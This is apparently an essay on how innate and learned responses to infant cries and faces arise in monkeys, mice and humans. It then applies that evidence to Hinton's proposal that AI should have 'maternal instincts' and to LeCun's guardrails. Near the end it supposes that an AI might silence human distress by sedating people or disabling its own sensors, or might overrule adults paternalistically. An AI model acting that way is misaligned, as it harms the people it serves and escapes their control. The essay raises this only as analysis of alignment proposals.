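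Robbins, Nishimura and colleagues (2010), in *Deficits in sensitivity to spacing after early visual deprivation in humans*, report that patients can tell apart faces whose eyes or mouths have different shapes, but remain worse than others at noticing differences in the spacing between the features. The patients saw faces for years after treatment and could have learned to detect them then, so these results don't show that the inborn part survived and the learned part suffered. They had also missed every kind of pattern in infancy, so their difficulties can't be attributed to a lack of faces in particular, whereas the monkeys' missing face areas can.

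The monkeys' social lives recovered better than their face areas. Arcaro and colleagues report that all three joined groups of other young monkeys and fitted in normally. They did not need to recognise faces to do this, because monkeys can also identify each other by voice, smell and behaviour. But they did need some interest in other monkeys, and they had it despite never having had the chance to learn that faces matter. Something besides the sight of a face must therefore also make young macaques want company.

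## Mice that learn to answer pup calls

A mouse pup outside the nest makes cries, known as pup calls, at roughly 40 to 80 kilohertz, far above human hearing. Its mother follows the calls and carries the pup back, and she will do the same for other mothers' pups. Most virgin females that have never lived with pups as adults ignore the calls, but most start retrieving pups after a few days in a cage with a mother and her litter. Experimenters can therefore compare females that have never been pregnant, with and without experience of pups, to find out how much of the response to an infant's cry is innate.

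Some virgin mice retrieve pups almost at once, while others attack them. Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, found that 6 of 27 virgins in a control group retrieved pups within 12 hours of moving in with a mother, though most needed at least two days. Moreno, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Hearing Vocalizations during First Social Experience with Pups Increase Bdnf Transcription*, gave 72 virgins of a different laboratory strain their first hour with pups. Twenty-one attacked, usually within ten minutes, and nearly all the others retrieved pups within the hour. Researchers who study learning usually exclude virgins that attack pups or retrieve them immediately, so the inexperienced virgins in most of these experiments had ignored pups when first tested.

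### Tuning to the rhythm of a call

Pup calls come in bouts of short syllables separated by gaps of varying length. In *Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior*, Schiavo, Valtcheva and colleagues (2020) used these gaps to separate innate responses from learned ones. Calls with gaps from 75 to 375 milliseconds could prompt retrieval, and the auditory cortex of experienced virgins responded across that whole range. In inexperienced virgins, the cortex responded well only to the most common gaps. Their behaviour was also more sensitive to calls with the usual rhythm than to faster or slower ones.

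The team traced this narrow tuning to the balance between excitatory inputs, which make a cortical neuron fire, and inhibitory inputs, which suppress firing. In inexperienced virgins, the inhibitory inputs weakened from one syllable to the next when the syllables came at the usual rhythm, so the neuron could fire. As virgins spent time with a mother and litter, their excitatory neurons began responding to a wider range of rhythms. Their inhibitory neurons, which had at first responded to all rhythms alike, became more selective and formed a boundary between pup-call rhythms and others.

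Schiavo and colleagues then played synthetic calls with altered rhythms to virgins living with a litter, and the virgins' neurons and behaviour adjusted to the new rhythms. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that these virgins retrieved pups up to 75 per cent of the time when they heard altered calls. Experienced virgins hearing such calls for the first time did so only 14 per cent of the time, although they retrieved pups more than 80 per cent of the time when the calls were normal. So the cortex starts with built-in tuning, and the sounds a mouse hears around pups determine which calls it learns to answer.

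Schiavo and colleagues call the initial sensitivity innate. It is present before the virgins have any experience of caring for pups, but it may not be innate in the narrow sense of needing no experience of the calls. Laboratory mice usually stay with their litter for about three weeks and can hear during the last week, so these virgins may have heard their siblings call.

Cortical responses to pup calls also differ in timing between mothers and inexperienced females. Liu and Schreiner (2007), in *Auditory Cortical Detection and Discrimination Correlates with Communicative Significance*, played 18 recorded calls to anaesthetised mice from both groups. Neurons fired about equally often in both, but in the part of the cortex tuned to the pitch of pup calls, firing in mothers peaked after about 17 milliseconds instead of 21 and lasted roughly half as long. This made it easier to tell from the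 neurons' activity whether a call had occurred, and which one.

Marlin and colleagues found a larger difference, with neurons in inexperienced virgins hardly firing to calls. The excitatory and inhibitory currents in these neurons were about as large as in mothers, but they did not match. Across calls, the strengths of the two currents correlated at 0.67 in mothers, 0.62 in experienced virgins and −0.13 in inexperienced ones. The two studies disagree about how strongly neurons in inexperienced mice fire, but both found that signals from the calls reach the cortex before the mouse has learned to answer them.

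The changes are fairly specific to this type of call. Tasaka, Guenthner and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic tagging of active neurons in auditory cortex reveals maternal plasticity*, labelled neurons that were active while mice listened to recordings. Compared with no recording, pup calls increased the number of labelled neurons about 1.8-fold in inexperienced females and more than 3.6-fold in mothers. The two groups responded similarly to a lower-pitched sound that pups make as they struggle to reach a nipple.

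### Oxytocin as a signal to learn

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth and nursing that also acts as a signal within the brain. Marlin and colleagues found that 20 of 36 virgin mice given oxytocin retrieved a pup within 12 hours of moving in with a mother, compared with 6 of 27 in the control group. When they paired recorded calls with oxytocin, neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond more strongly to the calls, because inhibition came into balance with excitation. Blocking oxytocin's receptors in the left auditory cortex of mice that already retrieved pups did not significantly affect retrieval, which suggests that oxytocin is needed mainly for learning. Temporarily silencing the left auditory cortex itself, however, reduced retrieval by experienced mice from 97 per cent to 49 per cent.

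In *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021) filmed virgin mice living with mothers and litters for days while recording from the hypothalamic region that makes oxytocin. Mothers chased the virgins back into the nest hundreds of times. Neurons in this region, including some that make oxytocin, became more active when a mother chased the virgin back, when the virgin first entered the nest, and when she saw the mother retrieve a pup. The neurons did not respond directly to pup calls. But stray pups tend to call during these events, so the virgin often hears calls while her oxytocin neurons are active.

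Virgin mice can learn to retrieve pups just by watching a mother do it. Of 19 virgins that watched through a clear barrier, 12 began to retrieve pups, compared with 2 of 18 behind an opaque barrier. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex before each viewing largely prevented this learning. Virgins housed with pups but no mother also learned to retrieve, though later, so a demonstration helps but is not essential.

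Carcea and colleagues also found a connection from the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that may contain newborns' face detector, to the oxytocin neurons. When they stimulated this connection in virgins behind an opaque barrier, four of five learned to retrieve pups, compared with one of six controls. The experiment was very small and did not show what the colliculus normally detects when a virgin watches a mother. But the connection is a path by which a crude visual detector could switch on learning about sounds.

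Morton and Johnson had wondered whether Conspec, as well as turning babies' heads, might send their learning system a signal to learn. Oxytocin seems to act as such a signal in mice. It makes the auditory cortex more likely to change in response to whatever the mouse is hearing, which would explain how virgins could learn synthetic calls. It is not a teaching signal in the strict sense, because it does not specify what the cortex's output should have been. In mothers, the call itself may help trigger the signal, since Valtcheva, Issa and Froemke (2023) found that prolonged calling activates oxytocin neurons.

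In *On oxytocin-sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*, Byrnes considers whether this system might help explain how innate responses attach to learned representations, and concludes that these neurons are not an important part of the explanation. They do seem unlikely to give the call its value, since hearing a call more clearly does not explain why a mouse would respond to it.

### Retrieving pups without approaching their calls

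Mothers and experienced virgins retrieve pups about equally well, which could mean that the call attracts both. McRae, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, tested this with the sound alone. Similar experiments had often let mice smell pups beforehand, and pup odour strengthens the cortical response to calls in experienced females, so McRae and colleagues kept pups and their bedding out of the test arena.

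The study compared three groups of mice. Inexperienced virgins had retrieved pups in at most one of ten trials. Experienced virgins had lived with a mother and litter for three to six days and had retrieved pups in at least seven of ten trials. Mothers had also retrieved pups in at least seven of ten trials, and they had raised two litters and weaned the second litter one to four weeks earlier. Each mouse then had two minutes to explore a Y-shaped arena in which one speaker played pup calls and another played white noise at the same average volume.

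The 18 mothers spent more time near the calls than near the noise (p = 0.0006). Neither the 14 inexperienced virgins nor the 13 experienced ones showed a significant preference. McRae and colleagues suggest that experienced virgins and mothers may retrieve pups for different reasons, or that experienced virgins need other cues, such as smell, before they respond to a call.

The evidence that the groups differ is weaker than this suggests. A result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups do not differ significantly, and the three groups did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.27). The paper gives the same p-value for a different test on a different measure, so one of the two may be a copying error. The mothers' preference was also brief. In mice that stayed for ten minutes, no group had a significant preference over the whole period.

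If the difference between mothers and experienced virgins is real, it could come from time spent with pups rather than from pregnancy or birth. McRae and colleagues describe the mothers' behaviour as innate and the virgins' as learned, but the mothers had spent weeks with two litters and the virgins only a few days with one. Virgins that helped to raise two whole litters might also approach the calls.

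Still, the experiment shows that successful retrieval is poor evidence that a call is attractive in itself. In a retrieval test, the mouse can also smell, see and touch a live pup, while the speaker test offers only sound. An experienced virgin could treat the call as a sign of a pup, and use it to find one, without being drawn to the call alone. Schiavo and colleagues' findings fit this idea, because altering the calls reduced retrieval by experienced virgins even when a real pup was there.

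### Activity across the whole brain

To look for a cause, McRae and colleagues played calls for half an hour to eight mice from each group and played nothing to another eight from each group. They then stained the brains for c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity, and made the brains transparent so that a microscope could image them whole. Software counted the labelled cells in 215 regions.

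When the regions were compared one by one, a mouse's group and the sound it heard helped to explain the counts in ten regions, but only two of these results, both in visual areas, survived correction for testing so many regions. McRae and colleagues acknowledge that their study had low statistical power for this analysis, so it could easily have missed real differences. They also found that the counts varied strongly between the four batches of brains. To reduce this problem, they included every condition in each batch and divided each region's count by the total for that brain.

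They then measured how strongly the counts in different regions correlated, a method they consider robust to batch effects. Two regions correlate if mice with high activity in one also tend to have high activity in the other. McRae and colleagues call this synchrony, although the correlation is across mice and doesn't show whether two regions are active at the same moment in one brain. Compared with hearing no recording, hearing pup calls raised the average correlation in inexperienced virgins and lowered it in experienced virgins and mothers.

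Out of some 23,000 possible pairs of regions, about 390 had correlations that passed a strict statistical test in inexperienced virgins, compared with 91 in experienced virgins and 24 in mothers. The correlations that passed were strongest in mothers. McRae and colleagues interpret this sparser but stronger network as a more specialised and efficient response to the calls.

But "sparser" and "stronger" are not separate findings. The correction for multiple tests becomes stricter when fewer correlations pass, so a sparse network will tend to contain only very strong ones. Each network is also based on only eight mice. Mothers differed significantly from inexperienced virgins (p = 0.038 for the number of links), but experienced virgins did not differ significantly from either group. Any batch effects left after the adjustments could also make regions' counts rise and fall together, although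 the balanced batches should have spread this problem across the groups.

One result does parallel the speaker test. Among regions that earlier research had linked to parental care, experienced virgins had a pattern of correlations more like that of inexperienced virgins than that of mothers. Some of these regions are involved in reward and emotion, so mothers may value the sound differently, though the correlations can't show this.

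McRae and colleagues propose that oxytocin causes the change across the brain. In the regions with the most oxytocin fibres, correlations during calls were lower in experienced virgins and mothers than in inexperienced virgins, whereas the regions with the fewest fibres showed no such difference. However, the team did not block or add oxytocin, and fibre density did not differ significantly between the groups.

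### What makes a pup worth retrieving

Inexperienced virgins favoured neither the call nor the white noise, so the call does not seem to be an innate reward for adult females, or so unpleasant that they try to escape it. The virgins froze more than mothers did, which may mean that they were wary, but the white noise was playing at the same time, so the calls may not have been the cause.

The built-in tuning is also a fairly weak guide for attention. It makes some calls easier for an inexperienced virgin to detect, but she usually leaves the pup where it is. The call is one of the things she learns about, and the tuning seems mainly to give that learning a head start. It doesn't seem to label moments for another system to learn from, as a crude detector might, because in virgins the mother, the nest and the sight of retrieval trigger the signal to learn.

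Contact with the pup is a better candidate for the source of value. Mothers and virgins can learn to follow an otherwise meaningless sound to a pup in a maze, which suggests that they want the pup rather than a particular sound. Moreno and colleagues found that a gene linked to memory was more active in the auditory cortex of virgins that heard calls while with pups than in that of virgins that heard calls without pups. But the experiment had no group that met pups without hearing the recorded calls, so the pups alone might have caused the increase.

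*Simultaneous Recordings of Neuronal Activities, Pup Calls, and Maternal Behaviors* (Zang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured overall activity in the left auditory cortex of 11 nursing mothers. Activity rose when a mother touched the pup she was about to carry, but not significantly when she only heard calls. The method adds up the activity of many neurons, so it could have missed a small group that responds to calls. Even so, contact evidently affects a part of the brain that researchers usually study for its response to sound. The recordings don't show whether contact is rewarding, but measuring how hard a mouse will work to reach a silent pup would help to answer that question.

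Hormones influence how mice care for pups, but the hormonal changes of pregnancy and nursing are not essential. Virgins learn to retrieve pups without them, and the mothers in the speaker test still approached calls weeks after they had stopped nursing. Moreno and colleagues removed the ovaries of all their virgins and gave some the hormone estradiol. Estradiol affected the rate of maternal behaviour, but most virgins that did not attack pups retrieved them without it, and it did not significantly change how many attacked. The pups were much alike, yet some virgins attacked them and others carried them back to the nest. A pup's value to an adult therefore depends on the state of the adult's brain as well as on the pup's signals.

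## Human responses to a crying baby

*Crying in the first 12 months of life* (Vermillet, Tølbøll and colleagues, 2022) pooled parents' reports from 17 countries and estimated that babies cry or fuss for about two hours a day at five to six weeks old. Adults usually find crying hard to ignore, whereas most inexperienced virgin mice leave a calling pup where it is.

The innate part of an adult's response to crying is hard to separate from the learned part, because no experimenter can raise people who have never heard a baby. People are still easier to study than mice in some ways, because they can rate what they hear.

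### What a cry sounds like

A baby's cry is high-pitched because babies have short vocal cords. The cries recorded for *Sex stereotypes influence adults' perception of babies' cries* had an average pitch of about 450 hertz (vibrations per second) and ranged from below 300 to about 650. Boys' and girls' cries hardly differed in pitch. The pitch usually falls during a cry, or rises and then falls, often with a tremor.

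Some cries also sound rough, or harsh, because their loudness fluctuates very fast or their vibration becomes irregular. A distressed baby pushes air harder through its larynx, which can make the vocal cords vibrate unevenly (Corvin, Massenet and colleagues, 2025, *Nonlinear acoustic phenomena affect the perception of pain in human baby cries*). The most irregular kind of vibration, called chaos, sounds like a burst of noise within the cry.

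The team analysed 304 recordings of 24 babies about two months old. Some came from bathing and dressing, when the babies were uncomfortable, and others from vaccinations. A single burst of crying lasted 1.3 seconds on average in discomfort and 2.1 seconds just after the needle went in. Chaos was 22 percentage points more common in the pain cries.

Eighty adults, half of them parents, then rated how much pain they heard in the recordings, from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 34 for cries without irregularities and 45 for cries with them. Since cries with irregularities might also be longer or higher-pitched, the team made synthetic copies of ten discomfort cries and added one kind of irregularity at a time, without changing pitch or length. Another 80 adults rated these copies. Adding chaos raised the ratings by 13 points among parents and by 9 among people with no experience caring for babies.

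Roughness alone therefore makes a cry sound more painful, even to inexperienced adults. But the ratings measure only what listeners thought the baby felt, not how the listeners themselves felt or whether they wanted to help.

### Listeners without children

The best-known evidence for a built-in human response comes from *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* by Young, Parsons and colleagues (2015). They recorded brain activity in 25 adults without children using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The participants listened for a target tone, and recordings of crying babies and crying women played between the tones.

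Activity in the auditory cortex differed between the two kinds of crying after about 100 milliseconds. About 30 milliseconds later, activity differed briefly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps judge how good or bad things are. A difference in the motor cortex followed at about 180 milliseconds. Young and colleagues suggest that the brain picks out a baby's cry and prepares the listener to act before the listener is aware of it.

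But the babies' cries had an average pitch of 444 hertz and the women's 340, and the babies' bursts of crying lasted nearly twice as long. Young and colleagues accept that pitch may explain the early difference in the auditory cortex. It could also explain the later differences if the regions involved respond to signals from the auditory cortex. The participants were not asked to do anything about the crying, so the experiment cannot show that the brain activity leads to care. Even without children of their own, people in their twenties have heard babies at home, on buses and in films for two decades, so their responses could be learned.

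Comparing mothers across countries doesn't show whether their responses to crying are innate or learned. In *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry* (2017), Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries. The mothers mostly responded to their babies' distress by picking them up and holding them, or by talking to them. In brain scans, American, Chinese and Italian mothers responded to crying in areas involved in moving and speaking, while women who had no children responded differently. Mothers in different countries could behave alike because they share an instinct, or because babies everywhere tend to calm down when held, which any mother can discover within days.

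Other animals can be tested with infant cries they have had no chance to learn. *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant distress vocalizations of diverse mammalian species* (Lingle and Riede, 2014) reports that wild mule deer and white-tailed deer mothers approached a speaker playing the cries of young seals, marmots, cats, bats and humans if the pitch was within the range of a fawn's cry or the experimenters had shifted it there. These deer lived on the Canadian prairie and had never met a seal pup, so their response extended to cries they had never heard. But they had heard fawns, and may have generalized from those cries.

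Deer also have reason to approach a fawn in trouble, but crocodiles may approach cries for a different reason. Corvin and colleagues cite an experiment in which adult Nile crocodiles were attracted to the cries of baby bonobos, chimpanzees and humans, and responded more intensely to cries with more acoustic irregularities, particularly chaos. Crocodile mothers guard their young, so a few of the animals may have come to help, but it seems more likely that most were looking for food. Because detecting distress can be useful to predators as well as parents, we can't tell what an animal wants just from its approach to a cry.

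### What carers learn

Parents learn to pick out their own baby's cry, which no innate template could specify in advance. Luders, Gaser and colleagues (2021) note in *Postpartum Gray Matter Changes in the Auditory Cortex* that mothers get better at this within a few days of giving birth. Gustafsson and colleagues (2013) found that fathers are just as good at it, and Bouchet and colleagues (2020) concluded that the skill depends on experience and exposure rather than on being a mother.

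Luders and colleagues also scanned 14 mothers within two days of giving birth and again four to six weeks later, and found that the auditory cortex had grown. The growth might reflect learning about the baby's sounds, or the brain might be recovering tissue it lost during pregnancy. They could not tell which, because they had no scans from before the pregnancy.

Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024), in *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, found that a baby's vocal signature is weaker in pain cries than in discomfort cries, which makes individual babies harder to tell apart when they are in pain. This may matter little to the baby, because a cry of severe pain is worth answering no matter whose child it is.

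Telling pain from discomfort takes practice as well. In a 2022 experiment by the same laboratory (described in Neuroscience News, 2022), parents of young babies could identify the pain cries of a baby they had never heard, while inexperienced adults typically could not. This result is compatible with the later finding that inexperienced adults hear more pain in rough cries if their inborn or early-learned response to roughness is weak. Seventy-one per cent of the discomfort cries also had some irregularity, so someone relying on roughness alone would often be wrong.

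A cry mainly conveys how urgent the problem is, and even experienced parents get little information from the sound about the cause. In *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, parents' explanations matched what eventually stopped the crying 75 per cent of the time, but parents also know when the baby last ate and slept. *The significance of an infant's cry* (2025) describes a neural network that could identify a baby's needs from recordings alone with at most 60 per cent accuracy.

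### Newborns who cry when others cry

Newborns, who have much less experience than adults, also react to crying. In 1971 Simner reported that three-day-old babies cried more when they heard another newborn cry than when they heard white noise, an artificial cry or an older baby's cry. Later experimenters also played babies recordings of their own cries and of monkeys' cries. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* (Ruffman et al., 2019) reports that newborns generally began crying sooner in response to another newborn than to any of these other sounds.

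Many psychologists have taken this response as an early form of empathy called emotional contagion, in which one individual's feeling spreads to another. The comparison with the baby's own cry is good evidence that not every harsh, high-pitched sound has the same effect. However, a baby has heard its own cry many times, so another baby's cry might be upsetting because it is new. A monkey's cry is also new, but it sounds different in other ways.

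*Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025) discusses further problems with the early experiments. Many used only one recorded cry, so an oddity of that recording could have produced the result. In some, babies heard crying for four to six minutes and became upset only after two or three. When experimenters played only one minute of crying, babies rarely became distressed.

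The pooled evidence does not resolve these objections. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses Reveal no Gender Difference in Neonatal Social Perception* (Karson, Minhas and colleagues, 2025) compared boys with girls and found no solid evidence of a difference. Lise Eliot, whose team reviewed six decades of newborn research for the paper, writes in GOOD that they combined nine contagious-crying experiments involving 387 babies. The result would be expected whether babies cry out of something like empathy or because the noise upsets them.

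In a more recent experiment, newborns' brains responded more strongly to crying than to spoken sentences (Dolan, 2026, *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds*). This fits a built-in sensitivity to cries, but a cry differs from a sentence in so many ways that it is hard to know what the babies were responding to.

Vreden and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison with 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the United Kingdom. Each baby heard a minute of crying and a minute of laughing, babbling or an artificial siren with the same pattern of loudness as the crying. The team used four different recordings of each sound and covered the mothers' ears so that the mothers could not pass on their reactions. They filmed the babies with a thermal camera because emotional arousal changes the temperature of the nose.

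The babies showed slightly more distress at the crying than at the siren, a difference of 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Their noses also changed temperature more, by about a quarter of a degree. The pattern was similar in a Ugandan city, a rural part of Uganda and north-east England. Vreden and colleagues conclude that babies respond to the emotion in a cry as well as to its unpleasant sound.

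That conclusion is plausible, but the siren matched the crying only in how its loudness varied. Corvin and colleagues' experiments suggest that chaos makes a big difference to how a cry sounds, and the siren may have had none. Laughter changed the babies' temperature about as much as crying did, so the camera was measuring arousal rather than distress. The temperature changes also did not predict which babies became upset. By ten months, babies have also had plenty of time to learn what crying means.

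Even if crying is contagious among babies, a baby that joins in is upset for itself and does nothing for the other baby, so its response isn't yet care.

### Comforting, leaving and harming

Adults often say that crying annoys or distresses them and also makes them want to help. Young and colleagues mention three possible motives for this response: a wish to end an unpleasant sound, a wish to relieve the baby's distress, and an evolved desire to keep one's children safe. All three usually lead to the same action. An adult who picks up a crying baby and quiets it has helped the baby and ended the noise.

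Brain scans lend some support to the idea that a cry alarms listeners more than it attracts them. *Towards a neural model of infant cry perception*, a meta-analysis by Witteman, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2019), combined data from 350 people. Cries activated hearing areas, areas involved in preparing movements, and a circuit that earlier research had linked to maternal behaviour, but not the reward pathway. Parents responded more than non-parents in a network linking emotion, sensation and movement.

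The missing reward response may reflect whose babies the participants heard. *Parental brain* (Piallini, De Palo and Simonelli, 2015) reviews experiments in which mothers' reward circuits responded to the sight of their own baby, particularly when it was smiling. Most of these experiments had only 10 to 22 participants. Still, it makes sense that a parent would find the baby rewarding and its crying unpleasant.

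An adult who only wanted the sound to stop could leave the room just as well as comfort the baby. Parents do sometimes leave, either to escape the noise or to protect the child. In a study that followed 178 babies to the age of 18 months, some parents let their baby "cry it out" a few times or often (Bilgin and Wolke, 2020). Many parents who do this are trying to teach the baby to fall asleep alone, and sit outside the door listening. Health workers also advise parents who feel they are losing control to put the baby down somewhere safe and walk away for a few minutes.

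Some adults respond to crying by hurting the baby. In *Infant crying and abuse* (2004), Reijneveld and colleagues surveyed parents of more than 3,000 Dutch babies. Of these parents, 5.6 per cent said that by the time their baby was six months old, they had smothered, slapped or shaken it at least once because of its crying. The true figure may be higher, since parents have good reason not to admit this. *Knowledge of Shaken Baby Syndrome Among Polish Nurses and Midwives* (2025) presents advice on coping with crying as a way to prevent such injuries. But only 58 per cent of the 110 staff surveyed knew that crying increases over the first weeks and peaks at two to three months.

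The parents who shook their babies presumably found the crying unbearable. The same urgency that usually makes an adult pick up a crying baby made them shake it, so a stronger reaction to crying would not necessarily have protected their children.

Parents buy baby monitors and keep them by the bed so that they will hear crying they could easily have slept through. This is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid noise. They care about the baby and use the cry to learn whether the baby is unhappy, even though they will lose sleep.

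Researchers could test whether adults respond to crying out of concern for the baby or because they want quiet. They could give adults one button that mutes the crying baby's microphone and another that brings someone to comfort the baby. People who only want quiet should be equally happy with either button. Testing parents and inexperienced adults, with familiar and unfamiliar babies, would show how much concern for the baby depends on having looked after one.

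### Hinton's maternal instincts and LeCun's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed the bond between mother and baby as a model for keeping artificial intelligence safe. At a conference in August 2025, he said that AI models should have "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects AI to become more intelligent than people and to seek more control, and thinks that trying to keep it submissive will then fail. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", according to Entrepreneur. He hopes for a future in which AIs "will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). If AI does not parent people, he expects it to replace them (Contemporary Quotations, *Hinton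 and AI*, 2025).

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had been recommending for years. LeCun would build AI systems that can act only to achieve objectives people give them, within built-in limits he calls guardrails. He named "submission to humans" and "empathy" as the two most important, and compared them to the drives that evolution built into animals. He also suggested that people's tendency to look after small, helpless animals may be a side effect of the drive to care for children.

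Hinton considers submission hopeless, while LeCun considers it essential. Both assume that engineers could build in something like a parent's concern, though Hinton said he did not know how.

Some of the evidence on crying is encouraging for people who want AI systems to care about humans. A baby can get a much stronger and more intelligent adult out of bed several times a night just by crying. Deer also approached crying seals and bats, which fits LeCun's suggestion that a parental drive can extend to other species. An AI system's drive would have to extend in this way for it to care about people.

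A cry draws an adult's attention much more reliably than it determines what the adult does next. A mother has few ways to quiet a baby, and most of the easy ones are good for the baby. An AI system that found signs of human distress unpleasant could stop them by helping people, sedating people or switching off its own microphones. A more capable system would have more ways to stop the signal, so Hinton's comparison becomes less reassuring as the gap in ability between AI and people grows.

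Adults are also a poor match for the babies in Hinton's analogy. Their crying is less noticeable than a baby's, and adults in trouble often don't cry at all. An AI system with a template for infants would miss most of the people it was supposed to look after, and one that treated every adult as an infant might overrule them for their own good. Human parents gradually give up control as a child grows, but the people in Hinton's analogy would always remain babies.

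LeCun's guardrail of empathy has a similar problem, because "empathy" covers both feeling distress in response to someone else's (contagion) and wanting to relieve that person's distress. Babies may show contagion within days of birth, without wanting to help. A machine built with only contagion would have another unpleasant signal to get rid of.

The parent with the baby monitor is a better model for what Hinton and LeCun want, because that parent could stop hearing the cry and chooses not to. It is still unclear how much of this concern comes from an inborn response to babies and how much from weeks of feeding and holding one. This matters for Hinton's proposal because an engineer might be able to copy an inborn response into a machine, but would have to give the machine the experience of caring for a baby to produce the rest.

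## Two programs that learn concepts from built-in hints

Programmers have tried giving a program a small hint and letting it learn the rest from experience, on problems much simpler than caring for a baby. One program starts with a kind of movement that hands often cause, and learns to find hands and judge where people are looking. Another starts with a table of which letters tend to follow which, and learns to read unlabelled letters. The designers know exactly what each program started with, so they can measure how much the hint contributes.

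### Hands that make things move

By the age of 6 to 10 months, babies expect hands to touch and move objects. Hands are hard to learn about because they are small and keep changing shape. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) wrote a program to test how a baby might learn to recognise hands without anyone pointing them out.

The program first detects "mover events", in which a moving region of the picture touches a still one and makes it move or change. It divides each video frame into squares of 30 by 30 pixels. It registers a mover event when a square is still for two seconds, movement enters and leaves it within a second, and the square is then still for another two seconds but looks different from before. A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence because the cup is gone afterwards, whereas a hand waving in front of the cup leaves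 the square looking the same. The rule doesn't require the program to recognize hands or cups, or even to find where one object ends and the next begins.

Babies are sensitive to one thing setting another in motion, but Ullman and colleagues leave open whether this sensitivity is innate or learned in the first months of life.

The team trained and tested the program on about 65 minutes of black-and-white video of people walking about, gesturing and moving objects on tables. They scaled the pictures so that a hand was about 40 pixels wide, roughly the detail a baby of three to six months could see from up to two metres away.

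In the first step, the program cut out a patch of the picture around each mover event and followed it for two seconds. It used 2,500 of these patches as examples of hands and 2,500 patches from the surroundings as examples of everything else. About 65 per cent of the tagged regions were hands. The rule also responds when one object knocks into another, and some videos included rolling balls.

A standard classifier trained on these patches was right about 97 per cent of the regions it labelled as hands (its precision), but it found only 2 per cent of the hands in the videos (its recall). It had learned from hands that were grasping things and recognised few other hands.

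The program then extended its own training set in two ways. It tracked each hand it had found for up to two seconds, which supplied pictures of the same hand in new shapes. It also learned where hands are relative to the rest of the body by following a chain of visual features from the face through other body parts to the hand. It could then learn new hand shapes from hands in familiar positions, and new positions from hands with familiar shapes. The first round of retraining used only the top-scoring 2 per cent of detections, and the next two rounds used the top 10 and 20 per cent. After three rounds, the program did almost as well as the same classifiers trained on hands that people had marked in every video.

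The program therefore had the mover rule, object tracking and a ready-made face detector built in, and it started the chain from the face detector. A newborn's template for faces might provide the same starting point.

To test whether the mover rule was necessary, Ullman and colleagues tried other ways of picking 2,500 regions that might be hands. When they chose the most eye-catching regions, the regions most likely to contain an object, or features typical of pictures of people, under 2 per cent were hands. Movement alone did better, at 17 per cent, but people also move their heads, legs and bodies. A classifier trained on movement alone was right in 27 per cent of its most confident detections, compared with 91 per cent for one trained on mover events from the same videos.

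A baby could also learn to recognise hands by watching its own. The team tested this by training a classifier on videos from cameras near adults' heads, but it never reached 5 per cent precision on other people's hands as they handled objects. One's own hands probably look too different from that angle.

The experiment is outdated as computer vision, since programs now find hands and estimate gaze far more reliably. The built-in hint was compared with methods available in 2012, so the results do not show that a large modern network would need it. The experiment is still useful for understanding the mechanism, because it shows that a rule with no description of a hand can supply the examples from which a learner works out what hands look like.

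### From hands to gaze

People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so a mover event also indicates where they are looking. When a mover event begins, the program finds the face in the picture and stores it with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new face is looking, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions, giving closer matches more weight. The mover event supplies a teaching signal in the strict sense, unlike oxytocin in mice.

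Ullman and colleagues filmed eight people moving objects around a table, trained the program on seven of them and tested it on the eighth, then repeated this for each person. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same pictures of faces. The test excluded 80 of the 887 pictures because either the program found no face or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees, which may have made it slightly easier.

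Real babies may get fewer of these lessons than the program did. Deák, Krasno and colleagues (2014), in *Watch the hands*, filmed 35 mothers playing at home with babies aged 3 to 11 months. While a mother held an object, her baby spent 47 per cent of the time looking at it. The babies looked at their mothers' faces only 13 per cent of the time. This is a problem for the mover account, in which babies need to see the face around the moment of contact.

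But the babies saw their mothers shift their gaze about twice a minute, more than three times as often as they would have if their looks had been timed at random. When a baby saw its mother looking at her own hands, it often looked at them next. Deák and colleagues conclude that babies see enough to learn to follow gaze, but they propose a different way of learning it. In their account, babies find it rewarding to watch someone handle an object, and they learn that they tend to see this when they look where their mother is looking.

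*Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* also favours simple learning. It reports that babies' accuracy at following gaze differed between horizontal and vertical directions, which is not predicted by theories that babies understand other people's attention. Babies may not need to follow gaze to share attention. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, tracked the eyes of one-year-olds and their parents during play and found that the pairs could coordinate their attention by watching hands instead.

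### Gaze following after late sight

Children who gain sight late can help test the mover account, because they miss only some of its cues. In *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022) studied Ethiopian children who had dense cataracts in both eyes from infancy until surgery at an average age of about 11. Before surgery, most were legally blind. They could tell which way a head was turned, but their sight was too blurred for them to tell where the eyes were pointing.

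After surgery, each child touched the nose of a face on a screen. Either the head or just the eyes then turned to one side, and 300 milliseconds later a balloon appeared on the same or opposite side for the child to touch. The turn did not predict where the balloon would appear, so a child who touched the balloon faster when the sides matched was following the turn automatically.

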